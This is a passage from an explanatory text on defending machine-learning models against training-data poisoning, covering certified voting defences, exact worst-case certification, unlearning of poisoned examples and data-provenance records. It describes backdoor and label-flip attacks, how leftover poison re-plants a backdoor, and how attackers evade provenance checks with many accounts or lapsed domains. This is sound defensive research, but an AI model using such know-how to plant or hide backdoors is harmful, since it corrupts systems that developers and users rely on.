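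Adding one poison must not move other examples into different parts. A hash function prevents this by computing each example's part number from that example alone, so clean examples stay where they are whatever the attacker adds. But altering an existing example can change its hash and move it to another part. This changes both parts, which could change two votes. The same 70 to 30 result is therefore safe against 19 added examples but only nine altered ones.

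According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool the models if they were trained on unpoisoned data.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each model learns from very little of it. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 100 parts would leave 500 images for each model. Every answer also requires running all the models, which would take a great deal of computation with large language models. Against attacks that only flip labels, Levine and Feizi reduce the loss of accuracy by letting every model learn from all the images without labels, plus the labels in its own part.

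On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half the test images against more than 500 added poisons. On CIFAR-10, they could do so against only nine, and all the successful attacks on that dataset described earlier used more. The vote may well resist more poison than the proof covers. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened the guarantee by using each example to train several of the voting models.

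### Calculating the exact worst case

A voting guarantee gives an amount of poison that is certainly safe, but larger amounts might be safe too. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact worst case for an ordinary training run. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Some of its variables are continuous, such as the weights, and others are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to flip a particular label.

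A solver then searches for more damaging attacks while proving tighter limits on the damage any attack could do. When the most damaging attack found reaches the limit, the developer knows the worst possible attack and how much damage it does. If the solver runs out of time first, the limit is still valid but may overstate the possible damage.

So far this works only for tiny models. Sosnin and colleagues used a single linear layer and datasets of 80, 100 and 320 training examples, and limited the solver to an hour per problem. On the 100-example dataset, it could prove the exact worst case for at most five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion to flip six.

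The result applies to one set of starting weights and one order of the data. Like Bose and colleagues' certificates, it also covers an attacker who responds during training. The method's main use for now is to check other methods. Faster certificates designed for larger models, such as Abstract Gradient Training, guaranteed only 0% accuracy on these small problems.

### Removing poison after training

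If the developer discovers the poison only after training, the surest remedy is to delete it and retrain the model, which can be very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods try to adjust the existing model instead. *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains that the result should ideally be equivalent to a model trained without the deleted data.

Unlearning works perfectly on the classifier with two class means. The developer subtracts the six poisons from the total for class A and recalculates the mean, which puts the boundary back at 0. In a deep network, each example affects the gradients of all later steps, so the developer can't simply subtract its effect.

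Unlearning doesn't always work, even when the developer knows exactly which examples are poison. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods under this assumption on models poisoned with label flips or backdoors. Their effectiveness varied a lot with the type of attack and its settings. One method could not maintain accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

Developers usually find only some of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that even full retraining can then fail, because the remaining poison plants the backdoor again. Whether this happens depends on the attack. If the developer of the toy classifier finds only four of the six poisons, retraining without them lowers the boundary from 0.214 to 0.077, and the target input at 0.2 is safe. Missing some of the poison is much riskier with a dirty-label backdoor that needs only 20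 poisons.

Schoepf and Foster developed an unlearning method that starts from the known poison and tries to remove the whole backdoor. Unlike retraining, it may remove the effect of poison that nobody has found. It lowered the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on.

An attacker can also slow down unlearning itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit crafted data and later ask the developer to delete it, as privacy law may entitle them to do. The data make some unlearning methods much slower, which wastes the developer's time and computing power even if the model remains accurate.

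### Records of where data came from

A developer who records the source of every training example can use one discovered poison to identify other suspect examples. If a poisoned picture came from a particular account or website, the developer can remove everything else from that source, including poison that looks normal. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) cites a defence of this kind proposed by Baracaldo and colleagues. Such records would help most when the developer has found only part of the poison, a problem that Schoepf and Foster describe.

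Records could also strengthen the voting defence. If the developer put all the examples from a source in the same part, an attacker with one account could change only one vote, however many examples they submitted. A 70 to 30 result would then be safe against 19 dishonest contributors. But if one source supplied a large share of the data, the model trained on that source's part would have much more data than the others.

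An attacker can get around this by using many accounts or buying many lapsed web addresses. A lapsed address may even have a good reputation from its previous owner, so the developer also needs file hashes. A record shows only where an example came from. With the resentful labellers in Grosse and colleagues' survey, somebody would first have had to notice that their labels were wrong. The record would then have shown which other labels to check.
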